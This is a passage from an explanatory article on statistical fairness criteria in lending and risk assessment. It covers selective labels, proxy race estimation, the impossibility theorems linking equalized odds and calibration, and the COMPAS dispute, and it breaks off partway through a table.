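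Another option is to predict the missing labels, a practice lenders call reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, including extrapolation from accepted applicants. These predictions can introduce their own bias. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 120 of Group 0's refused applicants would repay, but predicts only 70 in Group 1, where the true number is also 120. Group 1's estimated true positive rate is then 280/350, or 0.80, the same as Group 0's, so the measured gap disappears although no loan decision has changed. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the measured gap may exploit such errors.

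The most reliable remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. Sampling one in ten would mean 44 extra loans in Group 0 and 54 in Group 1. About 12 people in each group would repay, which suggests that about 120 of all the refused applicants in each group would have repaid a loan. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, and about 74 of the 98 loans would go bad.

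Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give a test that a regulator can use without such data to check whether an existing yes-or-no rule is clearly inefficient. If it is, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be. But they measure fairness here by acceptance rates, which don't depend on the missing labels. For other fairness measures, they assume that accepted and rejected applicants with the same features would have had the same outcomes on average.

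### When the decision changes the outcome

Sometimes everyone has a recorded outcome, but past decisions have changed some of those outcomes. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give the example of a school district that wants to predict which students need a tutor. Here Y = 1 means a student failed. A student who passed only because of a tutor has the label 0, the same as a student who never needed help.

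Mishler and colleagues therefore replace Y with Y⁰, the outcome that would occur without the intervention. A prediction satisfies counterfactual equalized odds if it is independent of group given Y⁰. For a yes-or-no prediction, the tool must flag the same share of each group among students who would fail without a tutor, and likewise among students who would pass without one.

In their simulation, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. The district already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and to 40% of the majority students who do. The tool satisfies ordinary equalized odds, flagging 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed in each group. The share of students in need that it flags depends on how often tutoring works:

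| Students in need who pass if tutored | Flagged, minority | Flagged, majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The tool misses more minority students because more of them had tutors in the past, so more of those who needed help have a record of success. If the district gave tutors only to the students the tool flagged, and tutoring worked half the time, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor would fall from 60% to 59%. If tutoring always worked, the share would fall to 38%.

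Nobody can observe how a tutored student would have done without a tutor, so the district has to estimate it from untutored students. This requires three assumptions:

- **Consistency:** a student's recorded outcome is the one that goes with the help that student received, and doesn't depend on who else had a tutor.
- **Positivity:** students of every kind had some chance of not getting a tutor.
- **Ignorability:** among students with the same group, prediction and recorded features, who got a tutor had nothing to do with who would have failed without one.

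Mishler and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of who gets a tutor. It starts from each student's predicted outcome without a tutor. For students who had no tutor, it adds the prediction error divided by the estimated chance of having no tutor. The error in the final estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so a good model can make up for a weaker one. The estimator doesn't correct for violations of ignorability.

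Error rates can be impossible to estimate for small groups using only untreated people. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, studied a hospital model for COVID-19 patients, for which an earlier analysis had to merge Asian, American Indian and other patients into one group. Their method starts from the error rate for all patients and adjusts it by how common the group is among the errors. This uses more of the data, but it requires assuming that group membership does not help predict the untreated outcome once the recorded features are known.

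### Wrong group labels

Suppose the tester assigns 20% of each group's members to the other group at random. Of the 560 repayers listed as Group 0, 480 really belong to it and 80 belong to Group 1. Of the 440 listed as Group 1, 320 really belong to it and 120 belong to Group 0. The measured true positive rates are

Group 0: (480 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.70)/560 = 0.786

Group 1: (320 × 0.70 + 120 × 0.80)/440 = 0.727

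The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.058 because each listed group now includes people from both groups. In general, random errors multiply the gap by a factor equal to the share of listed Group 0 repayers who belong there, plus the same share for Group 1, minus 1. Here the factor is 0.857 + 0.727 − 1 = 0.584. A tester who knows these shares can recover the true gap by dividing 0.058 by 0.584.

Random errors in group labels also weaken the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, because they make the classifier look fairer than it is. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) examines the case where a developer designs the adjustment with faulty group labels but applies it with correct ones. It proves that the adjustment cannot widen the gap between groups in either true positive or false positive rates if two conditions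 hold. Among people with the same true label and group, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the original prediction, and the two groups' rates of group-label error must add up to no more than 100%. If either condition fails, the adjustment can make the classifier less fair.

### Guessing race from surname and address

Often the tester has no group labels. American lenders are not allowed to collect borrowers' race for most loans other than mortgages. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census data to estimate the probability that a person with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

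A simple example with address alone shows why such estimates can go wrong. Suppose the lender's 1,000 repayers live in two neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Repayers | Share in Group 1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 10% | 79% |
| South | 500 | 70% | 73% |

Assigning everyone to the likelier group means comparing North with South, which gives a gap of 0.06. Counting each person towards both groups in proportion to the probabilities gives rates of 0.775 and 0.7375, a gap of about 0.04. Linear regression gives a gap of 0.10, because acceptance falls by 6 percentage points as Group 1's share rises by 60 points, so it would fall by 10 points if the share rose from 0% to 100%.

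The table doesn't show whether the lender treats the two groups differently within a neighbourhood, and the correct estimate depends on this. If the lender accepts 80% of Group 0's repayers and 70% of Group 1's in both neighbourhoods, as in the running example, the regression is correct. But a lender that treats everyone within a neighbourhood alike would produce exactly the same table, and then the weighted estimate is correct.

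*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compared such estimates on mortgage applications, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning each person to a single group generally overstated the gap, by an amount that varied greatly with the probability cutoff. Weighting tended to understate it. In the running example, weighting gives an estimate of 295 accepted repayers in Group 1, when the true number is 280, because it spreads loans evenly across everyone in a neighbourhood.

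### Bounds and corrections for proxies

Kallus and colleagues prove that one generally cannot determine error-rate gaps from proxies alone, and show how to calculate every value compatible with the data. For the two neighbourhoods, the difference between the groups could be anywhere from −0.37 to +0.40. Even this range assumes that the tester knows each group's share among repayers, whereas the census gives each group's share among residents.

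Their case studies show how much the ranges depend on the proxy. For 14,903 mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, every range for the gap in approval rates included zero. For an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the proxies were genetic variants correlated with both race and the right dose. The range was narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm identified Asian patients less often.

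A small sample with known group labels can narrow the range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) shows when the true gap must lie between the weighted estimate and the regression estimate. In the example, the gap would lie between 0.04 and 0.10 if Group 1's repayers do no better than Group 0's within each neighbourhood, and repayers in South do no better than those in North within each group. The tester uses the labelled sample to check that both patterns point the same way on average. On voter registration data, this method gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did.

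Another correction relies on surnames. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded features. Differences in outcomes between surnames then reveal differences between races, much as differences between neighbourhoods did in the regression. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes this assumption as often more credible than the one behind weighting, which is that race makes no difference to the outcome once name and place are known. But the surname assumption can fail if, for example, surnames distinguish recent immigrants from long-settled families of the same race. Both approaches also need accurate probabilities of each person's race.

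BISG is much less accurate for some groups than for others. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian American or Pacific Islander people, but only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. They tested how much such errors could matter for an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis, on a test set of 100,000 records of women on Medicare. When they assumed errors in the race probabilities were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates remained even with large errors. When they assumed the two were perfectly correlated and the probabilities were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups in the analysis overlapped. They consider an error that large unlikely.

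### What an auditor can still report

If the labels may be wrong, an auditor can report the gaps and state that they are for the recorded outcome, such as rearrest. A sensitivity analysis can then show how many labels would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion.

If the labels of refused applicants are missing, the auditor can still report each group's acceptance rate (56% and 46% for the lender) and the share of accepted applicants who repaid (86% and 61%). These figures are not error rates, but they don't depend on the missing labels. The auditor can also give a range for the true positive rates under stated assumptions, along with the breakdown figure of 2.1.

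If group labels are missing, the auditor can report the range of gaps consistent with a proxy for group membership. If some people have stated their group, the auditor can also estimate the gap among them directly. People who state their group may differ from those who don't, so a random sample with a high response rate is more useful than a larger sample with a low one.

An auditor of American car loans usually lacks both group labels and some true labels, because the lender does not know applicants' race or whether those it refused would have repaid. The range of possible differences in true positive rates between groups must allow for both unknowns, and will often be too wide to show which group is worse off.

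## When can equalized odds hold together with calibration or equal acceptance rates?

An auditor who lacks the true labels of refused applicants can still compare the groups' acceptance rates and the share of accepted applicants in each group who repay. Equality on either measure is a separate fairness criterion. If base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds almost always fails both criteria. The conflict between equalized odds and the second criterion was at the centre of a public dispute over COMPAS in 2016.

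### Sufficiency, calibration and precision

To test equalized odds, we sort people by what they did and compare how the lender treated them. To test sufficiency, we sort people by how the lender scored them and compare what they did. Sufficiency requires the true label Y to be independent of the protected attribute A given the score R:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) for every score r

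If 75% of the people in Group 0 who score 640 repay, then 75% of those in Group 1 who score 640 must also repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a lender would otherwise have an incentive to take people's group into account as well as their score.

Calibration within groups also requires the score to be the actual probability of repayment, so that in every group, 75% of the people who score 0.75 repay. *Classification* shows that a lender can calibrate any score that satisfies sufficiency by relabelling its values. For example, if 75% of the people who score 640 repay, the lender replaces 640 with 0.75.

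A yes-or-no prediction has only two values, so sufficiency requires two rates to be equal across groups. The first is precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of accepted applicants who would repay. The second is negative predictive value, the share of refused applicants who would default. The original lender meets neither requirement. Its precision is 86% for one group and 61% for the other, and its negative predictive values are 73% and 78%, respectively. Equal precision alone is called predictive parity.

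A score that is calibrated in each group can still give unequal precision once someone applies a threshold, because the mix of scores above the threshold can differ between groups. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a score of at least 0.5, and the accepted applicants all score either 0.9 or 0.5. If half of those in Group 0 score 0.9, but only a quarter of those in Group 1 do, precision is 0.70 in Group 0 and 0.60 in Group 1.

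Models often satisfy sufficiency without being trained to. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, a model with low prediction error is also close to calibrated within groups. In an example in *Classification*, an ordinary random forest that predicts income from American census data is nearly calibrated for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women. This happens only if the features reveal group membership. Because ordinary training tends to produce calibration, it also tends to produce unequal error rates where base rates differ.

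### The conflict with equal acceptance rates

A group's acceptance rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate. Under equalized odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so subtracting one group's acceptance rate from the other's leaves

acceptance gap = (TPR − FPR) × base-rate gap

The gap in acceptance rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the lender accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its predictions don't help distinguish between them.

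The lender that satisfied equalized odds after adjustment had a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30 in both groups. Its acceptance gap is (0.70 − 0.30) × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.08, which equals the difference between its acceptance rates of 0.54 and 0.46.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives an example of a selection rule that satisfies both equalized odds and equal acceptance rates but is useless. A bank preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers, 33% of whom repay on time, and from young workers, 10% of whom do. In each group, it selects 30% of those who repay on time and 30% of those who don't, which is no better than drawing lots. The paper recommends comparing the groups' base rates before using equal acceptance rates as a test of fairness. This test is common in law and professional practice because it needs no true labels.

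With three or more outcomes, equalized odds and equal acceptance rates can hold together without a lottery. Suppose a lender accepts 90% of the people who will pay on time, 50% of those who will pay late and 10% of those who will default, in both groups. If the shares of these outcomes are 40%, 20% and 40% in Group 0, and 30%, 40% and 30% in Group 1, the lender accepts exactly half of each group. Most other mixes of outcomes would give the two groups different acceptance rates.

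### The conflict with equal precision

Precision is the number of accepted repayers divided by the number of people accepted:

precision = TPR × p ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The adjusted lender accepts 420 repayers and 120 defaulters in Group 0, and 280 repayers and 180 defaulters in Group 1. Its precision is 420/540 = 0.778 in Group 0 and 280/460 = 0.609 in Group 1. So 22% of approved loans fail in Group 0 and 39% in Group 1, although the lender's error rates are the same in both groups.

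The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the number of repayers for each defaulter:

odds among accepted applicants = (TPR ÷ FPR) × odds among all applicants

Group 0 as a whole has 1.5 repayers per defaulter, and Group 1 has 0.67. Accepting 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group multiplies both ratios by 7/3, to 3.5 and 1.56 among accepted applicants. Equalized odds makes the multiplier the same for both groups, so Group 0's ratio remains 2.25 times Group 1's however accurate the classifier is, as long as the lender accepts some defaulters. If it accepts none, precision is 1 in both groups.

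### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranges the same relationship to give the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision for both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

The version in *Classification* rules out one exception by assuming a false positive rate above zero. A lender that accepts half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters has equal error rates and a precision of 1 in both groups. Its decisions still don't fully satisfy sufficiency, because 57% of the people it refuses in Group 0 would default, compared with 75% in Group 1.

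Kleinberg and colleagues prove a related result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people with score r, a fraction r have Y = 1, in every group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with Y = 1 have the same average score in every group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people with Y = 0 have the same average score in every group.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" proves (Theorem 1.1) that calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class can all hold only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The balance conditions require groups to have the same average score among people with the same outcome. Separation implies both conditions because it requires the whole distributions of those scores to match. Calibration and separation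 can therefore hold together only in the same two cases.

The running example shows how the proof works. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to its number of repayers, because this is true of the people at each score. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so

Group 0: 400x + 600y = 600

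Group 1: 600x + 400y = 400

Subtracting one equation from the other gives y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every repayer must score 1 and every defaulter 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and giving everyone the base rate as a score would satisfy all three conditions.

The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a panel of human experts too. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. For example, if repayers score 0.70 on average in both groups, calibration fixes the average for defaulters at 0.45 in Group 0 and 0.20 in Group 1. If repayers average 0.99, defaulters average 0.015 and 0.007.

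### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and it described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of everyone the tool had assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

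COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide advised that supervision agencies take more interest in both. Here a positive prediction is bad for the defendant. The counts were:

| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
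| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Both sides of the dispute could draw on these eight numbers:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 0.45 | 349/1,488 = 0.23 |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 0.28 | 461/966 = 0.48 |
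| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 0.63 | 505/854 = 0.59 |
| Negative predictive value | 990/1,522 = 0.65 | 1,139/1,600 = 0.71 |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 0.51 | 966/2,454 = 0.39 |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio rose to about three.

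Northpointe replied with its own analysis of the data, arguing that the right test was predictive parity and that COMPAS passed it. *Response to ProPublica*, published by equivant, which now sells COMPAS, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp separately argued for calibration and found that COMPAS passed that test too. ProPublica had itself reported that the tool's precision and its ability to rank defendants by risk were similar for both races.

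The two sides also argued about samples. Northpointe objected that one of ProPublica's models made the tool look less accurate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that this model accounts for time, so it could properly include people with less than two years of records.

Both sets of figures can be right because they divide the same counts by different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly labelled as higher risk make up 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 37% of those labelled higher risk. The 349 white defendants wrongly labelled as higher risk make up 23% of the white defendants who were not rearrested and 41% of those labelled higher risk. Chouldechova's formula shows that, with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with equal precision had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative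 rates or both.

Northpointe's case is weaker for the low-risk label than for the high-risk label. The difference in precision could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. But among defendants labelled low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were rearrested, and the interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 9 percentage points. At this cutoff, COMPAS came close to equal precision but did not fully satisfy sufficiency.

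Differences in age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge account for only part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for those differences, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The data also contain errors. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that about 4% matched a score to the wrong person's records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year data sets. A data set that kept too many reoffenders would inflate the base rates and precision. It would leave the error rates unchanged if the extra people resembled other reoffenders of their race, because each error rate covers only people who share the same true label.

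### Does requiring only one equal error rate avoid the conflict?

For yes-or-no decisions, equal opportunity can hold together with equal precision. Suppose a lender accepts 420 repayers and 180 defaulters in Group 0, and 280 repayers and 120 defaulters in Group 1. The true positive rate and precision are both 0.70 in each group, but the false positive rate is 0.45 in Group 0 and 0.20 in Group 1. The lender must therefore be much better at recognizing defaulters in Group 1, which has more of them.

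Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, studied the same question for calibrated scores. They redefined the false positive rate as the average score of people with Y = 0, and the false negative rate as 1 minus the average score of people with Y = 1. They prove that a calibrated score can equalize one of these rates, or one weighted combination of them, across groups, but can equalize both rates only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal.

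Their method withholds information about some members of the group whose scores are more accurate. Suppose repayers have an average score of 0.80 in Group 0 and 0.70 in Group 1, and the groups' base rates are 0.60 and 0.40. Because the scores are calibrated, defaulters must average 0.30 in Group 0 and 0.20 in Group 1. The lender picks half of Group 0 at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of 0.60. Group 0's repayers now average 0.70, the same as Group 1's, and the scores are still calibrated. But Group 0's defaulters now average 0.45, so the gap between the two groups' defaulters has grown from 0.10 to 0.25.

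Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error rates, assuming the developer cannot improve the original scores. They find this result unsettling because the solution helps nobody in Group 1 and makes predictions worse for randomly chosen people in Group 0.

Sometimes even this is impossible. The least informative calibrated option is to give everyone in Group 0 a score of 0.60, so that group's repayers can never average less than 0.60. If Group 1's repayers averaged 0.55, the lender could not make the two averages equal. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to equalize the average scores of people who did not reoffend in the COMPAS data. On the Adult income data, they could equalize the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew.

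### A calibrated score with equal-error decisions

The theorems apply when both criteria concern the same output. A lender can instead require its score to be calibrated and the decisions it makes from that score to satisfy equalized odds. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when this is possible with a single cutoff for everyone.

The adjusted lender provides a simple example. Give each applicant, as a score, the share of people with the same group and decision who would repay:

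| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 420/540 = 0.78 | 180/460 = 0.39 |
| Group 1 | 280/460 = 0.61 | 120/540 = 0.22 |

This score is calibrated within each group by construction. A lender that accepts everyone who scores above 0.50 makes exactly the adjusted decisions, which satisfy equalized odds.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that applying a common cutoff to a calibrated score can produce a given classifier if, in every group, the classifier's precision is at least as high as the cutoff and the share of repayers among refused applicants is below it. A lender that breaks even at an 82% chance of repayment could not use the scores in the table, because it would refuse everyone. More informative features make the conditions easier to meet.

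They applied the method to COMPAS scores. The resulting scores were calibrated, and using them to label defendants as higher-risk gave equal error rates for Black and white defendants. This doesn't contradict the failure that Pleiss and colleagues reported, which concerned average scores rather than errors at a cutoff.

Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender that uses survey data to predict whether people can pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. Equalizing the true positive rates of more and less educated applicants raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Both groups' true positive rates became 0.727, up from 0.661 for the less educated and down from 0.795 for the more educated. When the lender instead left out sensitive features, its loss was 0.591, and the rates fell to 0.518 and 0.603.

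The method's drawbacks are that it randomizes some people's scores and leaves precision unequal (0.78 and 0.61 in the table). To someone who sees only the decisions, approval still implies a different chance of a positive outcome in each group.

### How large is the unavoidable gap?

With base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, exact equalized odds leads to these gaps:

| TPR | FPR | Acceptance gap | Precision gap |
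|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

As a model's predictions improve, equalized odds conflicts less with equal precision but more with equal acceptance rates, so a developer who improves a model cannot expect the gaps between groups in both precision and acceptance rates to shrink.

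Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study predictors that nearly satisfy both separation and sufficiency. One of their measures of the violation of separation is the conditional mutual information between prediction and group given the true label. The corresponding measure for sufficiency is the conditional mutual information between true label and group given the prediction. If the features reveal group membership, the best achievable combinations of the two violations form a convex curve, so the first small relaxation of exact separation improves sufficiency the most, and each further step improves it less.

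A predictor that is not on this curve can improve on both separation and sufficiency. The original lender's violations were 0.0064 nats for separation and 0.0216 for sufficiency. Adjusting it to satisfy equalized odds reduced these to 0 and 0.0169, but also made the decisions less accurate.

If the features do not fully reveal the group, sufficiency may be impossible. In an extreme case, a lender that knows nothing about its applicants must give everyone the same score, even if 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay. Benger and Ligett see this as a further argument against withholding the protected attribute. They also show that equalized odds and sufficiency can hold together exactly in a few unusual cases. Suppose a lender identifies every defaulter but confuses some late payers with people who pay on time. If the ratio of late to on-time payers is the same in both groups, and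 the lender confuses them equally often in both, then both criteria hold even if one group defaults more.

For COMPAS, the unavoidable gaps are moderate. If the tool had had the same error rates for white defendants as it did for Black defendants, its precision would have been 0.63 for Black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants. It would have labelled 59% of Black defendants and 56% of white defendants higher risk, so equalized odds would have come close to demographic parity.

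Equal precision would also have been possible with smaller gaps in error rates than ProPublica found. Suppose precision is 0.59 for both races and white defendants' error rates stay the same. Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 0.28 to about 0.7 to match the false positive rates. A smaller rise would leave a gap of about 0.09 in each error rate, compared with the measured gaps of 0.21 and 0.20. The tool would then identify only 44% of Black reoffenders instead of 72%. Given equal precision, the base rates therefore made some violation of equalized odds unavoidable, but less than half of what ProPublica measured.

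## Does a gap show that a system is unfair?

A gap alone doesn't prove that a system is unfair, and a system without one may still be unfair, according to Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds. They offered the test as a way to find and measure possible problems, which someone who knows the field then has to investigate. To support this view, they showed mathematically that two lenders can produce identical statistics even though one scores applicants partly by group and the other scores them only by wealth.

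### Two lenders with the same statistics

Suppose a lender knows applicants' past financial activity and which languages they speak at home, which reveals their group. One group repays more often than the other. The financial record is related to group only through repayment, so the two groups have equally good records among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. A score based on the record alone therefore satisfies equalized odds. The lender can predict repayment more accurately by adding points for everyone in the group that repays more often, but the resulting score violates equalized odds.

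In one hypothetical case, a lender knows only each applicant's wealth. One group is richer on average, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, not on group. The most accurate score is wealth. Hardt and colleagues thought that using this score did not seem directly discriminatory, but it violates equalized odds because repayers in the richer group still tend to be richer than repayers in the poorer one.

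To make the two cases coincide, Hardt and colleagues code group and repayment as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, and put half of the applicants in each group. The profiling lender's applicants follow these rules:

- The chance that someone in group a repays is 1/(1 + e^(−2a)), which is 88% for a = 1 and 12% for a = −1.
- The financial record is X₂ = Y + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
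- The most accurate score is R = A + X₂.

The wealth lender's applicants follow different rules:

- In group a, wealth X₃ is a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1. A share 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) of the group comes from the one with mean a + 1, and the rest from the one with mean a − 1.
- The chance that someone with wealth x repays is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), whatever the group.
- The most accurate score is R = X₃.

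How often each combination of group, label and score occurs depends on the sizes of the groups, the distribution of scores within each group, and the chance of repayment at each score in each group. The groups are the same size in both cases. The profiling lender's score is a + Y + noise, so it is normally distributed with a mean of a + 1 among repayers and a − 1 among defaulters. Wealth has the same two distributions, mixed in the same proportions.

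Without the financial record, the odds that someone in group a will repay are e^(2a) to 1. By Bayes' rule, a record of x₂ multiplies those odds by e^(2x₂), giving e^(2(a + x₂)), or e^(2R). At a score of r, the chance of repayment is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2r)) in both groups, the same as for wealth.

If either lender accepts everyone with a score above 0, which means a better than even chance of repayment, the rates are:

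| Group | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A = −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Any test that uses only group, true label and score must give the same result for both lenders. This applies to demographic parity and sufficiency as well as to equalized odds. A regulator who wanted to ban profiling but allow lending by wealth could not use any of these tests to tell the two lenders apart.

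Equalized odds also requires opposite corrections from the two lenders. The profiling lender must score people on X₂ alone instead of using group. The wealth lender must start using group, because the best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₃ − A. Someone with a wealth of 0.5 would score −0.5 in the richer group and 1.5 in the poorer one, so the lender would refuse one of two equally rich people and accept the other. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action. They defend it by arguing that the uncorrected score is more strongly correlated with group than repayment is (0.83 against 0.76 with these distributions), so relying on it exaggerates the difference between the groups.

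Access to the features doesn't solve the problem either. If a data set contains language, financial record and wealth, and wealth always equals the sum of the other two, the data fit both accounts. An investigator needs to know what the features mean or what causes what. For example, evidence that people became more likely to repay after unexpectedly inheriting money would support the wealth lender's account.

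### One cutoff, unequal error rates

Unequal error rates can also arise when a lender judges everyone by the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, consider a decision maker who estimates each person's risk accurately and applies a single cutoff. Error rates then depend on how risk is spread on either side of the cutoff, and that spread usually differs between groups. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because error rates count people far from the cutoff (the margin) as well as those near it, whose decisions are close.

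The original lender in the running example could have worked this way. Suppose its information sorts applicants into four sets:

| Applicants | Number | Chance of repaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, stronger files | 560 | 86% | Accept |
| Group 0, weaker files | 440 | 27% | Refuse |
| Group 1, stronger files | 460 | 61% | Accept |
| Group 1, weaker files | 540 | 22% | Refuse |

A lender that accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying will produce the earlier confusion tables, with their unequal error rates, even though it uses one cutoff for both groups and makes as few mistakes as possible with the information it has. To achieve equal opportunity, it would have to reject one in eight of the Group 0 applicants it had accepted, who had an 86% chance of repaying, while still accepting Group 1 applicants with a 61% chance.

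Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the paper, give an example based on a survey of about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects about 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans in the survey. If doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would screen 79% of the Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of the white Americans without it. Equalizing these rates would mean skipping some Asian Americans at higher risk and screening some white Americans at lower risk. Since doctors can screen as many people as they like, nobody would gain from the change.

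They also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single cutoff gives groups different false positive rates. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the gap. The theorem explains why exact equality is rare, but we can't use it to determine whether inframarginality accounts for a particular gap of 0.10 or 0.20.

One way to find out is to compare the repayment rates of applicants in each group who score just above the cutoff. If 82% repay in Group 0 and 90% in Group 1, the lender has held Group 1 to a higher standard. If the rates are equal, the lender has applied the same standard to both groups, at least as measured by the information in the score.

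Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn against treating a group's false positive rate as a measure of its well-being. Suppose the police in Broward County arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offences, COMPAS labelled them all low risk, and none reoffended. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% (805 out of 1,795) to 29% (805 out of 2,795), even though no defendant had received a better label and 1,000 more people had been arrested. In 2021, the philosopher Robert Long also argued against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

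### What a single cutoff leaves out

The case for a single cutoff depends on accurate estimates of risk, and their accuracy depends on what information the decision maker collects. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that discriminates by looking only at applicants' postcodes. They use the example to show that calibration is not enough for fairness, but it also shows that error rates can reveal this kind of discrimination.

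Suppose 70% of applicants in North repay and 40% in South do, whatever their group. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, 800 from Group 0 live in North and 800 from Group 1 live in South. The bank ignores income and credit history, gives everyone their neighbourhood's repayment rate as a score, and accepts anyone above 50%. These are the results:

| Measure | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
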